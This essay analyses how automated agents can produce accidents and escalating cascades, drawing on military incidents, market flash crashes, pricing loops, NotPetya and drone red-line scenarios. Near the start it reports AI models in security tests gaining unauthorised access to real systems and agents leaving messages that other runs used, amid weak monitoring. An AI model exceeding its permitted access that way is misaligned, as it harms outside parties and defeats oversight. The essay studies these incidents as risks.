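AISI published its account a week after the alarm and contacted the people affected. Rival armed forces would find it much harder to be this open, because the logs they would need to prove an accident would also show their rivals what their agents can do.

A government that takes an accident for an attack may still decide that responding is too dangerous, so failing to persuade it otherwise does not always lead to a wider conflict. A paper in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, discusses the Iranian airliner that the USS *Vincennes* shot down in 1988. The United States called the shooting an accident, but Iran's leaders treated it as deliberate aggression, and Ayatollah Khomeini urged Iranians to go to the front and fight America. Yet about two weeks later, Iran accepted a United Nations call for a ceasefire in its war with Iraq. One common explanation is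 that its leaders thought the United States was joining the war against them and that they could not win.

Responses also tend to be milder when no one has died. The Forge cites the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, who found that the loss of a drone draws less aggressive retaliation than the loss of a crewed aircraft. In 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump ordered a strike on Iran but cancelled it less than an hour before it was due. The United States carried out cyberattacks on Iranian radar and missile batteries instead. This favours the use of machines, although the paper argues that leaders also take more risks when only machines are in danger.

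### The near-misses nobody hears about

Near-misses become public mainly when someone catches the error and later talks about it. Petrov's story came out only in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Even organisations that look for their own errors can overlook them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 test transcripts that found three incidents in which the company's models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In August 2026, Anthropic discovered another incident, dating from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

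Scientific American quotes Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, on a series of such incidents at several organisations. He thinks they share one failure, which is that nobody was monitoring the tests. If he is right, there are probably more cases than the known ones. AISI has begun searching its old transcripts for them and had scanned around 40,000, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

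This kind of selection can make human checks look more reliable than they are. Suppose 100 serious errors occur, people catch 50 of them, and luck keeps the other 50 from causing harm. If 20 of the caught errors become public but only 2 of the others do, someone relying on the public record would conclude that people catch 91 per cent of serious errors, when the true figure is 50 per cent.

The record can also exaggerate the danger, because an obvious false alarm that an operator dismisses in ten seconds does not make the news, and a source who describes a near-war gets more attention than one who describes a routine correction.

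The absence of an accidental nuclear war is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If 20 serious false alarms have passed without one, the risk per alarm could still be as high as 14 per cent, because at that rate 20 alarms in a row would pass without a war about one time in twenty. The record is also subject to survivorship bias, since a full nuclear war might have left nobody to study it.

### Are accidents normal?

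The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. He developed the idea after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Such systems combine interactive complexity, meaning that small failures interact in ways nobody foresaw, with tight coupling, meaning that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, though they may be rare. Extra safety devices help less than people expect because each one adds more parts that can interact.

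A false alarm during the Cuban missile crisis shows what he meant. Scott Sagan describes it in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of accidents involving American nuclear weapons. On 28 October 1962, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. A test tape simulating such an attack had been running just as a satellite came over the horizon. Neither event was a problem by itself. Officers learned that the warning was false when the predicted time of impact passed without an explosion.

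The AISI test fits the theory fairly well. The institute had good reasons for allowing internet access and removing safeguards, and it had given earlier models the same access. The danger came from combining these choices with faulty instructions, weak monitoring and a more capable agent. The agents also interacted in an unforeseen way when one left public messages that agents in other runs found and used.

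Perrow's theory also explains why such systems are hard to manage. Complex systems need people on the spot who are free to use their judgement, as Petrov did, but tightly coupled systems need strict rules set in advance, because there is no time for judgement. Autonomous agents make both problems worse, because machine speed tightens the coupling and adding more agents increases the complexity.

The main weakness of the theory is that it does not predict how often accidents will happen, so a supporter can count any accident as confirmation and dismiss decades without one as luck. Researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control found organisations that had run dangerous, fast-moving systems for years with few serious accidents. Sagan compared their view with Perrow's and found that the history of American nuclear weapons supported Perrow's more. But commercial flying has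 become far safer since 1984, largely because airlines and regulators investigate crashes and near-misses and share what they learn. Rival states are unlikely to do the same with their military agents.

Another reply is that machines also remove human errors. People misread maps and panic, and in the account by Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the *Vincennes*, not the ship's combat system, misidentified the airliner, though The Forge blames the system. The Forge answers that the error rate is the wrong measure. The number of errors that go unnoticed and their severity matter more, and people are poor at supervising machines they have come to trust.

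Both sides have a point, and whether the software is safer depends partly on how many decisions it makes. Suppose that analysts produce 1,000 assessments a year, get 2 per cent wrong, and catch 90 per cent of the mistakes, so that 2 get through. Software that gets only 0.5 per cent wrong is safer even if its supervisors catch just 70 per cent of the mistakes, because 1.5 get through. But if the software is so much faster that the agency now produces 10,000 assessments a year, 15 get through. The software remains safer only if the agency uses the time saved for checking. The thousand targets struck on the first day of the Iran war suggest that armed forces are more likely to use it to make more decisions.

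## How automated trading produced sudden crashes

Unlike accidents, cascades can happen without any fault. The best evidence on cascades comes from financial markets, because exchanges record every trade and regulators can find out who made it.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

The crash began in a futures contract called the E-mini, which is in effect a bet on the S&P 500, an index of the share prices of large American companies. One contract was then worth about $55,000. Traders post orders on an electronic exchange, each giving a price and a quantity. Anyone who wants to sell immediately takes the highest-priced buying order, and when the orders at that price run out, the next sale is at a lower price. The quantity of waiting orders is called the market's depth, and in a deep market a large sale barely moves the price.

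Much of the depth comes from intermediaries, who buy from current sellers and sell to later buyers. They earn a little on each trade and try to hold little at any time. The fastest are high-frequency traders, whose programs react in thousandths of a second. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) uses records that identify every account to study trading in the E-mini on 6 May, the day of the crash, and the three days before it. Of the 15,422 accounts that traded on 6 May, it classes 16 as high-frequency traders and 179 as slower market makers. Those 16 accounted for about a third of all trading on the earlier days.

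Share prices had been falling since the morning because of worries about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a further fall in shares it owned. The program's target was to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. Kirilenko and colleagues quote this rule from the final report by two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

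The rule can speed up selling even when few people want to keep the contracts, because volume counts every change of hands. It looks cautious because heavy trading usually means that plenty of people are buying. But suppose the program sells 100 contracts to a fast trader, who sells them to another, who sells them to a third. Volume is now 300, although nobody has yet bought the contracts to keep. Because of this trading, the program sells 27 more contracts in the next minute, when it would have sold only 9 if the first buyer had kept them.

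The strength of this feedback depends on how much trading each sale sets off. If every contract the program sells leads to five contracts' worth of trading, its own sale included, the program sells 1.8 times as fast as it would in response to the rest of the market's trading alone. At ten contracts, it sells ten times as fast. Above about 11, which is 1 divided by 0.09, the selling speeds up every minute and never levels off.

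The real figure is hard to establish, because many others were trading heavily that afternoon. The program sold everything in about 19 minutes. At the average volume of the previous three days, it would have needed about two hours and twenty minutes.

### Thirteen minutes down, 23 minutes up

At first, intermediaries bought some of what was being sold. High-frequency traders bought about 3,000 contracts in the first ten minutes, but then some of them began to sell aggressively. Other firms bought E-minis at the lower price and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. Meanwhile, there were fewer and fewer buyers for E-minis. In the 14 seconds up to 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, nearly half of the market's total, but their combined holdings changed by only about 200 contracts.

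By 2:45:28 the price had fallen 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes, and with the day's earlier losses it was more than 9 per cent below its high. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1 per cent of the depth at the start of the day.

At that moment the exchange's software halted trading for five seconds. Many investors leave stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price drops to a certain level. According to CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the software halts trading when the latest trade would trigger a chain of these orders long enough to move the E-mini by more than six index points, or a little over half a per cent. When trading resumed, the price steadied, and over the next 23 minutes it rose by 6.4 per cent.

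The mutual fund's program sold about 35,000 contracts during the fall and the other 40,000 in roughly six minutes while the price was recovering. Once enough buyers were present, the market could absorb even faster selling. The shortage of buyers therefore seems to have mattered more than the size of the order.

Some shares fell much further than the index. About 86 per cent of securities stayed within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price, but a few traded at one cent. Market makers who did not want to trade had left "stub quotes", offers at absurd prices that met their formal duty to quote a price. When the real buying orders ran out, automatic sales went through at the stub prices. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades were at least 60 per cent away from the 2:40 price, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

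### Did fast traders cause the crash?

Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash. These traders' combined holdings rarely exceeded 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and followed much the same pattern on 6 May as on the others. In the final version of the paper, published in 2017, the researchers add that all the intermediaries together, fast and slow, never held more than 6,000 contracts. The mutual fund was trying to sell more than twelve times that many.

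The 2014 version also argues that fast traders made the crash worse. Suppose buy orders for only 100 contracts remain at a price of 1,000.00. Fast traders who see the price is about to drop sell to those last buyers, then offer to buy at the next price down, 999.75. If the selling continues, they buy the contracts back and make $1,250. On the three calmer days, high-frequency traders made 34 per cent of all sales to waiting buyers, but 55 per cent of the sales that used up the last 100 contracts before the price fell.

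This kind of trading costs slower market makers a little money each time, so they choose to hold smaller positions and can absorb less when a large order arrives. In a falling market, it also uses up the remaining buy orders sooner. Both effects are plausible, but Kirilenko and colleagues could not measure the cost to market makers directly because the CFTC had stopped giving academics access to the data.

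The abstract of the 2017 version leaves out the claim that fast traders made things worse and reports only that their pattern of trading did not change when prices fell. The two findings are compatible, because a program that behaves exactly as it did the day before can do harm when conditions change. If that happened, testing the programs on calm days would not have revealed the danger.

The main dissent concerns what triggered the crash. In Euromoney's *Securities trading*, Eric Hunsader, chief executive of the market data company Nanex, dismisses the mutual fund's program as the cause and blames a trader who bought 3,000 of the fund's contracts and resold them all within 50 milliseconds. He says the resale used up the buy orders at ten price levels, and the burst of price changes then overwhelmed the systems that process market data. Nanex also argued that the fund's program never demanded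 an immediate sale. But a 2016 study by Menkveld and Yueshen, cited by Kirilenko and colleagues, found that half of the program's orders were limit orders, which set a minimum price, and half were market orders, which sell immediately at whatever price is available.

Hunsader has a point about the program's share of the selling. It sold about 35,000 contracts during the fall, while the traders whom Kirilenko and colleagues class as determined sellers sold 94,101 in total. The CFTC and SEC's preliminary report also notes that the same company and others had made similar hedges before. In 2015 US prosecutors added another suspect, the London trader Navinder Sarao, who later pleaded guilty to placing orders he meant to cancel. But all these accounts mainly concern which sales set off the crash, and with so few buyers left, the market might have crashed after any of them.

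### Crashes shorter than a second and a half

If trading programs often set each other off, there should be many small crashes as well as the famous one. For *Abrupt Rise of New Machine Ecology Beyond Human Response Time* (2013), the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues searched US share prices from January 2006 to February 2011 for runs of at least ten consecutive price changes in the same direction that moved a share by more than 0.8 per cent in less than 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520, or about 14 every trading day. These events were much more common at durations below about a second, which they interpret as a shift from a market of people and machines to one of machines alone.

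The count is weaker evidence of cascades than it appears. Johnson and colleagues had prices but not the traders' identities, so they could not tell whether programs were reacting to one another. Golub, Keane and Poon studied similar events from four very volatile months in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) and attributed them more to market rules than to machines. US rules allow a type of order that trades at successively worse prices on one exchange without waiting for better prices elsewhere. A single large order of this type can cause ten price changes in a row even if no other trader reacts.

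The threshold is also low for cheap shares, since a $10 share that drops by ten cents, one cent at a time, counts as a spike. The spikes show that prices can jump before a person could respond, but many of the 18,520 may each have come from a single clumsy order.

### Knight Capital: one firm's runaway program

On 1 August 2012, a single fault at the American broker Knight Capital caused enormous losses in 45 minutes but did not set off a wider crash. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to a routine software update. Knight used eight servers to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. A technician copied the new code to only seven, and the eighth still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003.

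The new code reused a switch that had once turned that function on. When orders carrying the switch reached the eighth server, the old function started up. The function had originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter to another part of the program in 2005 and never retested the old code. The server therefore kept sending orders after the customer's order had been filled.

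Knight Capital's trading program turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Closing these positions cost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for every minute the program had run.

People had several chances to stop the unwanted trades. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the old function, but the e-mails weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't linked to any system that could block further orders. Once trading began, senior staff saw the position growing but could not quickly tell where it came from. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those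 servers run the old function too.

Knight's orders moved prices by more than 10 per cent in 37 of the 154 stocks, and the firm accounted for over half the trading in those 37. The SEC does not report a move of even 5 per cent in about half of the 154. Many of the traders who took the other side of Knight's bad trades profited. The accident was severe and happened at machine speed, but the damage fell mostly on Knight, which shows that a fast runaway program does not necessarily produce a cascade.

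### The Treasury market: a crash upwards with no clear trigger

The market for US government bonds, called Treasuries, is among the deepest in the world. On the morning of 15 October 2014, the yield on the ten-year bond fell from 2.02 to 1.86 per cent in about six minutes, then climbed back to 1.99 per cent in the next five. A bond's yield falls when its price rises, so the price jumped by roughly 1.4 per cent and then gave up most of the gain. That would be a modest move for a share but is extraordinary for this bond.

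Staff of the U.S. Treasury, Federal Reserve Board, New York Fed, SEC and CFTC searched the trading records and found no single cause, according to *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015). The only notable news that morning was a slightly weak retail sales report at 8:30. A surprise of that size would normally have lowered the yield by about 0.02 percentage points, but the yield fell by 0.11 points in 25 minutes. The sharpest move came more than half an hour after that, with no news. None of the large trades earlier that morning was unusually large, and the staff could not link any of them directly to the jump.

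The records show that market depth had collapsed beforehand. Between 9:30 and 9:45 it was about 20 per cent of its average for the year. Firms that trade their own money, almost entirely by computer, cut the size of their orders but kept their buying and selling prices close together. Banks widened the gap between their prices and for a while offered few or no bonds for sale. Some participants switched off their automated quotes and traded by hand.

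Trading volume was six to ten times its usual level. As in 2010, a market could be very busy even though few participants were willing to hold anything for long. Unlike E-mini prices in 2010, Treasury prices reversed without a trading halt at any point in the 12 minutes. The main electronic platforms for the bonds had no circuit breakers at the time.

The absence of a trigger makes it harder to prevent such events by watching for large or reckless orders. It is also a reason for caution about the 2010 crash, where a very large order was easy to find and may have received too much of the blame.

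### Forced selling in October 2025

The crypto crash of 10 October 2025 had an obvious trigger. Bloomberg's *Trump Tariffs Upend Crypto Market, Trigger Record Liquidations* (2025) reports that Bitcoin fell by more than 12 per cent after President Trump announced an additional 100 per cent tariff on China. Bloomberg's *Crypto’s Record Selloff Sparks Intrigue Over Who Got Wiped Out* (2025) reports that a record $19 billion in bets was wiped out, and attributes that scale to borrowing, automatic sales and a shortage of buyers at an odd hour.

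Many crypto traders bet with borrowed money, and the exchange's software closes their positions when their losses approach the amount they deposited. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) gives the example of a trader who deposits $1,000 to bet $10,000 on a rising price. A 10 per cent fall would wipe out the deposit, so the exchange sells the position when the price is down 9 per cent. The sale helps push the price lower, which can lead the exchange to close other traders' positions too.

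If the price drops by 12 per cent before the exchange sells, the trader has lost $1,200 and someone else must cover the missing $200. Exchanges keep insurance funds for this. When a fund runs out, the software closes the positions of traders who were winning and uses part of their profits to fill the gap. On Hyperliquid, an exchange whose records are public, the software closed $2.1 billion of positions this way in 12 minutes. Chitra estimates that it took $45 million to $52 million more from the winners than it needed to. Winners who had made the bet to protect coins they held elsewhere lost that protection, and may have had a reason to sell the coins.

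The best measurement of this apparent cascade found only a weak chain reaction. Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, used Hyperliquid's records to estimate that each dollar of forced selling set off about 10 to 20 cents of further forced selling. At 20 cents, each round of selling is a fifth the size of the one before, so an initial dollar leads to a total of 1 / (1 − 0.2), or $1.25. The chain reaction therefore added about 11 to 25 per cent to the selling that the original shock had forced.

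One reason is that Hyperliquid's own backstop took over 63 per cent of the forced sales without putting them on the open market, which kept them from pushing the price down. The chain reaction may have been stronger on exchanges with weaker backstops, which Garcia Seuma could not measure. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) reports that Bitcoin, Ether and Solana, which are widely traded, fell by roughly 10 to 20 per cent, while several coins with fewer buyers lost more than half their value.

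### What a market cascade needs

Three conditions recur in these crashes, to varying degrees. Many programs respond to the same signal, usually the price. Their responses strengthen that signal, which prompts more responses. The traders who normally absorb shocks also withdraw from the market.

| | Common signal | Amplifying reactions | Withdrawal of those who absorb shocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
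| E-mini, 2010 | Falling price, rising volume | Selling sped up with volume | Buying orders below 1% of the morning's depth |
| Knight, 2012 | None; the fault was inside one firm | Little sign of any between firms | Little sign of it; others took the opposite side |
| Treasuries, 2014 | Price moves without news | More buying as prices rose, more selling as they fell | Depth at about 20% of its average |
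| Crypto, 2025 | Tariff news, then falling prices | 10 to 20 cents of extra forced selling per dollar | Shortage of buyers, partly offset by a backstop |

A common signal can do great damage with hardly any chain reaction. If 1,000 programs each sell $1 million of a coin on the same news, the market has to absorb $1 billion at once. If each dollar of selling triggers another 15 cents of selling, the chain reaction adds only $176 million. Because a chain reaction can also produce a sudden crash and many automatic orders, an observer could easily mistake many programs reacting to one event for programs reacting to one another.

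When buyers withdraw, a weak chain reaction of forced sales can become a strong one. Garcia Seuma treats the strength of the chain as the product of how far a given sale lowers the price and how much forced selling a given fall in price triggers. If a sale of $100 million lowers the price by 1 per cent, and each 1 per cent fall forces another $15 million of sales, total sales come to about $118 million and the price falls by 1.2 per cent. If most buyers have left and the same first sale lowers the price by 5 per cent, it forces $75 million of further sales. Those sales force more in turn, until the total reaches $400 million and the price has fallen by 20 per cent.

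Real markets may be less prone to chain reactions than this example. In the seven crypto crashes that Garcia Seuma studied, the two quantities tended to move in opposite directions, so their product stayed small, and it did not predict how severe a fall would be. But even without a chain reaction, the loss of buyers in the example makes the first sale five times as damaging. The evidence is therefore stronger for the third condition than for the second.

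Each intermediary has a good reason to withdraw, because a market maker who keeps buying while the price falls loses money on every purchase and cannot know whether the selling will last a minute or a month. Other traders limited the damage in 2010 and 2014. Prices had moved so far from what people thought the assets were worth that traders could expect to profit by trading the other way, and enough of them did so within minutes.

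## Whether conflicts can cascade as markets do

Traders calmed the price moves of 2010 and 2014 by trading against them for profit. Nobody profits in this way from calming an exchange of attacks, so a cascade between armed rivals could go further than one in a market. But it could also be much harder to start, because rivals have less contact with each other than traders do.

The argument that conflicts can cascade as markets do has four premises: rival agents respond to each other's acts, each response provokes a stronger one, nobody can stop them in time, and the harm lasts. Lasting harm makes a cascade worse in conflict than in trading, because nobody can undo a death or a sunken ship the way exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades of the 2010 flash crash.

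### When replies die out and when they grow

Trading programs all see the same price and are in constant contact with one another, but rivals in a conflict often see little of each other. An intruder who copies files quietly may give the victim's agents nothing to respond to, and a victim who does notice can change the passwords and stop there.

Let *r* be the chance that an attack draws a reply, and *k* the ratio of the reply's harm to the attack's. Each round of replies then does, on average, *rk* times as much harm as the round before. If rivals answer 30 per cent of attacks and hit back 1.5 times as hard, *rk* is 0.45, and the total harm averages 1 / (1 − 0.45), or about 1.8 times the first attack's. If they answer 80 per cent, *rk* is 1.2, and the average harm grows with each round.

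Even then, most exchanges end quickly. The chance of reaching a tenth reply is 0.8¹⁰, or 11 per cent, but that reply does 58 times the original harm. There is about a 40 per cent chance that eight exchanges in a row will all end before the tenth reply, and a government that saw only those eight could wrongly conclude that its rules were safe.

Retaliation can escalate without automation. In February 2018, according to The Forge, an armed Iranian drone entered Israel from Syria. Israel shot it down and attacked the airbase it had come from. Syrian missiles then brought down an Israeli F-16, and Israel struck Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus. The exchange stopped after Russia intervened. By contrast, the United States protested but did not strike back in 2023 after a Russian fighter collided with an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea while trying to dump fuel on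 the drone's sensors.

Leaders chose how to respond in both cases, but the owner of an autonomous agent makes much of that choice in advance. An order to counterattack after every intrusion sets *r* close to 1, even for the many intrusions that a tired official would have ignored.

### The Amazon pricing loop

In 2011, software used by two Amazon booksellers drove up the price of a biology textbook. Both sellers had *r* at 1 and no upper limit. The biologist Michael Eisen, in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, worked out their rules by checking the prices every day. Each rule made some sense by itself. One seller, profnath, apparently wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. The other, bordeebook, charged 27 per cent more than profnath. Eisen guesses that bordeebook did not own a copy and would have had to buy profnath's to fill an order.

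The sellers changed their prices only about once a day, so a climb from around $100 to $23.7 million would have taken about seven weeks. Either seller could have stopped it on any of those days, but neither was looking. A cascade can therefore happen without machine speed if nobody is paying attention.

It also stayed confined to two listings. When Eisen's colleague first looked for the book, Amazon listed 17 copies. The two new ones cost more than $1.7 million each, while the 15 used ones started at $35.54. The extreme prices did not raise the others, presumably because the other sellers' rules did not respond to them.

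Resetting the price did not fix the problem. On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed it down to $134.97. But by 23 April the price was back up to $237.19, according to Anderson's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011). Three days later, The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011) reported that profnath had dropped out.

One bookseller could end the loop alone without losing anything. In a conflict where both sides' agents attack only in reply, one side can also end the exchange by stopping, but it has to leave the last attack unanswered and, as Velez-Green warned, leaves itself open to more.

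### Seven machines attacking each other

In August 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a hacking tournament for machines only. DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) describes how seven systems competed for almost ten hours, with nearly $4 million in prizes. The systems played on a purpose-built network with no connection to the outside world.

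Each machine ran its own copies of the same programs, which contained hidden flaws. In each of 96 rounds it could patch its copies, attack its rivals' copies or do nothing. The organisers explain the scoring in Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), *House Rules*. For each program, a machine's score was the product of three numbers:

- availability, from 0 to 1, for how well the program worked;
- security, which was 2, or 1 if any rival broke in;
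- attack, which was 1 plus the fraction of the six rivals whose copies the machine broke into.

Scores were multiplied by 100, so a working program earned 200 points a round if nobody broke into it and 100 if somebody did. Breaking into one rival's copy added 33 points to the score of a working program that nobody had broken into, and breaking into all six rivals' copies added 200.

Mayhem won with 270,042 points. *The only winning move* (fuzyll, 2016), a competitor's blog post, calculated from the published data that a machine that did nothing throughout the contest would have scored 258,500 and placed third. That estimate may be too high, since some attacks that failed against patched programs might have worked against the idle machine's unpatched ones. Mayhem did nothing for about the last 30 rounds because data was reaching it too slowly.

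Doing nothing scored well because the machines broke into only 20 of the 82 programs. Installing a patch took a program offline for a round, so patching before an attack usually just lost points. After a break-in, a patch saved more points than it lost if the program stayed in the contest for more than two rounds. At least two teams also seriously harmed themselves by installing faulty patches that slowed their own services.

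The machines attacked throughout the day, but the scoring kept the contest from escalating. Retaliation earned no more points than an unprovoked attack. A machine could capture and reuse a rival's attack, but that only brought their scores closer together. Once one rival had broken into a program, the program's owner lost no more security points for further break-ins to it that round. No attack could remove a rival from the game, and each machine could launch at most ten attacks a round on each of a rival's programs.

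One team partly got around these limits. After scoring, its attacks left the victim's processor running in an endless loop, which could slow the victim's other programs. The organisers had tried to prevent that kind of sabotage by limiting traffic, and they did not measure whether the loops changed the scores.

The contest is good evidence that machines can fight at high speed without escalating if retaliation gains them nothing, but it is weak evidence about states, because an attacker that can disable its rival's agents gains an advantage that the contest's scoring ruled out. The low rate of successful attacks is also a poor guide to 2026, when agents are far better at finding flaws.

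### NotPetya: spread without an exchange

On 27 June 2017, Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a program that permanently scrambled the data on computers it infected. They distributed it through the update servers of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that most businesses in Ukraine used. It then spread from each infected machine to others by using a flaw in Windows and stolen passwords. WIRED's *The Untold Story Of NotPetya, The Most Devastating Cyberattack In History* (2018) reports that it brought down the network of a large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds and infected part of a transport hub in 16 seconds.

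NotPetya entered Maersk, the world's largest shipping company, through a single computer in Odessa that had M.E.Doc installed. Staff in Copenhagen ran through the offices telling colleagues to unplug their machines, but disconnecting the global network took more than two hours. The attack disrupted 17 of the company's 76 port terminals. NotPetya even reached Russia's state oil company. The White House estimated the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion.

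People could not stop NotPetya in time, and much of the harm lasted. A Pennsylvania hospital group lost critical systems, including those for cardiology, for about a week and administrative systems for almost a month, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020). But NotPetya spread by copying itself, not through rival agents responding to each other, so it would have done the same damage even if nobody had owned a system that could retaliate.

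Governments responded slowly. The White House blamed Russia on 15 February 2018, nearly eight months after the NotPetya attack (Axios, *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation*, 2018). It promised "international consequences" but would not specify them (Government Executive, *White House Threatens 'Consequences' for 2017 Russian Cyberattack*, 2018). The United States imposed sanctions that March and criminally charged six Russian officers in October 2020.

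An automatic counterattack would have been much faster, but it would probably have been aimed at the wrong target. An agent that traced the infection to its apparent source would have found the M.E.Doc servers, which belonged to a small family-run firm in Kyiv that was also a victim. Inside Maersk, the trail led to the company's own office in Odessa. Investigators and governments needed months to decide whom to blame and how to respond, which also gave people time to calm down.

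### The outages of November 2026

Several failures close together can look like a cascade even if none of them caused another. In November 2026 Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US aviation regulator and the National Security Agency all had outages within about a week. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that conspiracy theories spread on social media. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the latest outages were linked or had a malicious cause. Microsoft partly blamed a failure during a server upgrade, according to Grantham-Philips and colleagues.

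Such clusters can occur by chance. Suppose outages big enough to make the national news occur independently, at an average of one a week. A year then has about a 17 per cent chance of containing a calendar week with five or more. At an average of two a week, the chance is 94 per cent.

Something may well have raised the average number of outages. AI tools are finding many new flaws, and organisations that rush to patch them can break their own systems. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, judges that the outages were probably unconnected, though the weaknesses behind them might be related. If so, the outages would resemble a market in which many programs sell on the same news without reacting to one another.

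An official denial within days is not conclusive, given how long NotPetya took to attribute. But the ordinary explanations are more likely than a hidden attack that struck five very different organisations and left no trace. The greater danger may have been a mistaken response. Hackers had also breached an unclassified CIA system, so a defensive agent looking for coordinated attacks could have wrongly concluded that this real intrusion and five unrelated failures were a single attack. If it had standing permission to retaliate, its error could have started a real cascade.

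### Red lines that trigger each other

The AI researcher Andrew Critch and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman make the most extreme version of the argument in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which describes ways AI could kill all or almost all people. In one, states give AI systems control of huge drone fleets and write their "red lines" into the software. Leaders who want to look tough in negotiations tighten these rules. When one side crosses a line, the other's drones automatically attack with too much force. That attack crosses one of the first side's more serious lines, and so on.

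Whether such a chain grows depends on how severe each reply is compared with the red line that triggered it. Suppose both sides score attacks by severity and have red lines at 10, 20, 40 and 80. If their drones reply at twice the level of the highest line reached, an incident of severity 10 leads to replies of 20, 40, 80 and 160. If they reply at three quarters of that level, even an incident of severity 40 leads only to replies of 30, 15 and then 7.5, which is too low to trigger another.

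Lowering the threshold for a reply can be dangerous even when the reply stays the same. Suppose instead that each side answers any incident above 20 with an attack of 15. One incident above 20 draws one reply, and the exchange ends. If one side lowers its threshold to 12, there may be one more reply. If both do, every reply exceeds the other side's threshold, and the exchange continues until somebody intervenes or runs out of weapons. Testing either side's rule alone would not reveal the danger, as with the booksellers' programs.

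Publishing the lines would help each side avoid crossing them and check how the two sets of rules would interact. But governments often prefer to keep the lines vague, partly so that a rival cannot safely do everything just short of them.

In Critch and Tsimerman's account, leaders find it hard to reverse the process because the machinery is difficult to recall and backing down looks weak. Both obstacles are realistic over a few hours or days, but they are much less convincing as reasons to continue until almost everyone is dead. A war on that scale would give both governments an overwhelming reason to accept looking weak, and the drones would still need fuel, repairs and working factories as the population died. Critch and Tsimerman present the story as a possibility to avoid, not a forecast. Its early steps could plausibly turn a border incident into a serious battle.

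### Which conflicts come closest

The table gives a rough judgement of how well four kinds of conflict fit the premises.

| Conflict | Do agents answer each other? | Do replies grow? | Too fast to stop? | Does the harm last? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drone swarms at close range | Almost certainly | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Networks with automatic counterattack | Yes, if they detect the attack | Depends on their orders | Yes | Partly, since backups can restore data |
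| Fleets and armies | Often, but people can hold fire | Sometimes | Usually not | Yes |
| Cyber-espionage | Rarely | Seldom | Often | Yes, since secrets stay stolen |

Drone swarms fit the comparison with markets best, but the damage they can do is limited. If two swarms of 500 drones meet, they can destroy at most 1,000 drones and whatever is within their reach. The conflict can grow beyond that only if other forces join, and most of those are slower.

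Networks that counterattack automatically are less like markets, because their agents may fail to detect an attack or may be instructed to respond mildly. But the damage has no comparable limit. A counterattack can reach systems that neither side meant to hit, and if it spreads by itself, as NotPetya did, it can disable companies and hospitals in countries outside the dispute. The attacker may run out of unused software flaws, but a single flaw in a widely used program can be enough to cause widespread damage.

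The risk in this case depends heavily on what the agents are permitted to do. Agents that only detect intrusions, isolate infected machines and restore data give a rival's agents no attack to answer. A chain of retaliation becomes possible when both sides also let their agents strike at whoever appears to have attacked them.

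## What changes when there are many holders

When only two countries are in a contest, an agent with orders to strike back at its attacker has one suspect, but with a hundred holders it has 99. The number of holders also affects how many pairs could clash, what a first strike can achieve, and how many outsiders could start a fight between two others. Some of these effects make conflict more likely and others less likely.

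### More pairs, but few quarrels

A group of *n* holders contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that could clash. Two holders make one pair, 10 make 45 and 100 make 4,950, so ten times as many holders make roughly a hundred times as many pairs.

Most pairs of holders have nothing to fight about. The 193 member states of the United Nations make 18,528 pairs. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites a count of 61 armed conflicts involving at least one government in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. Most of these were not between two countries, but even if all 61 had been, they would have involved only about one pair in 300. If each holder has three serious rivals however many other holders exist, the number of hostile pairs grows in proportion to the number of holders, from 15 among 10 holders to 150 among 100.

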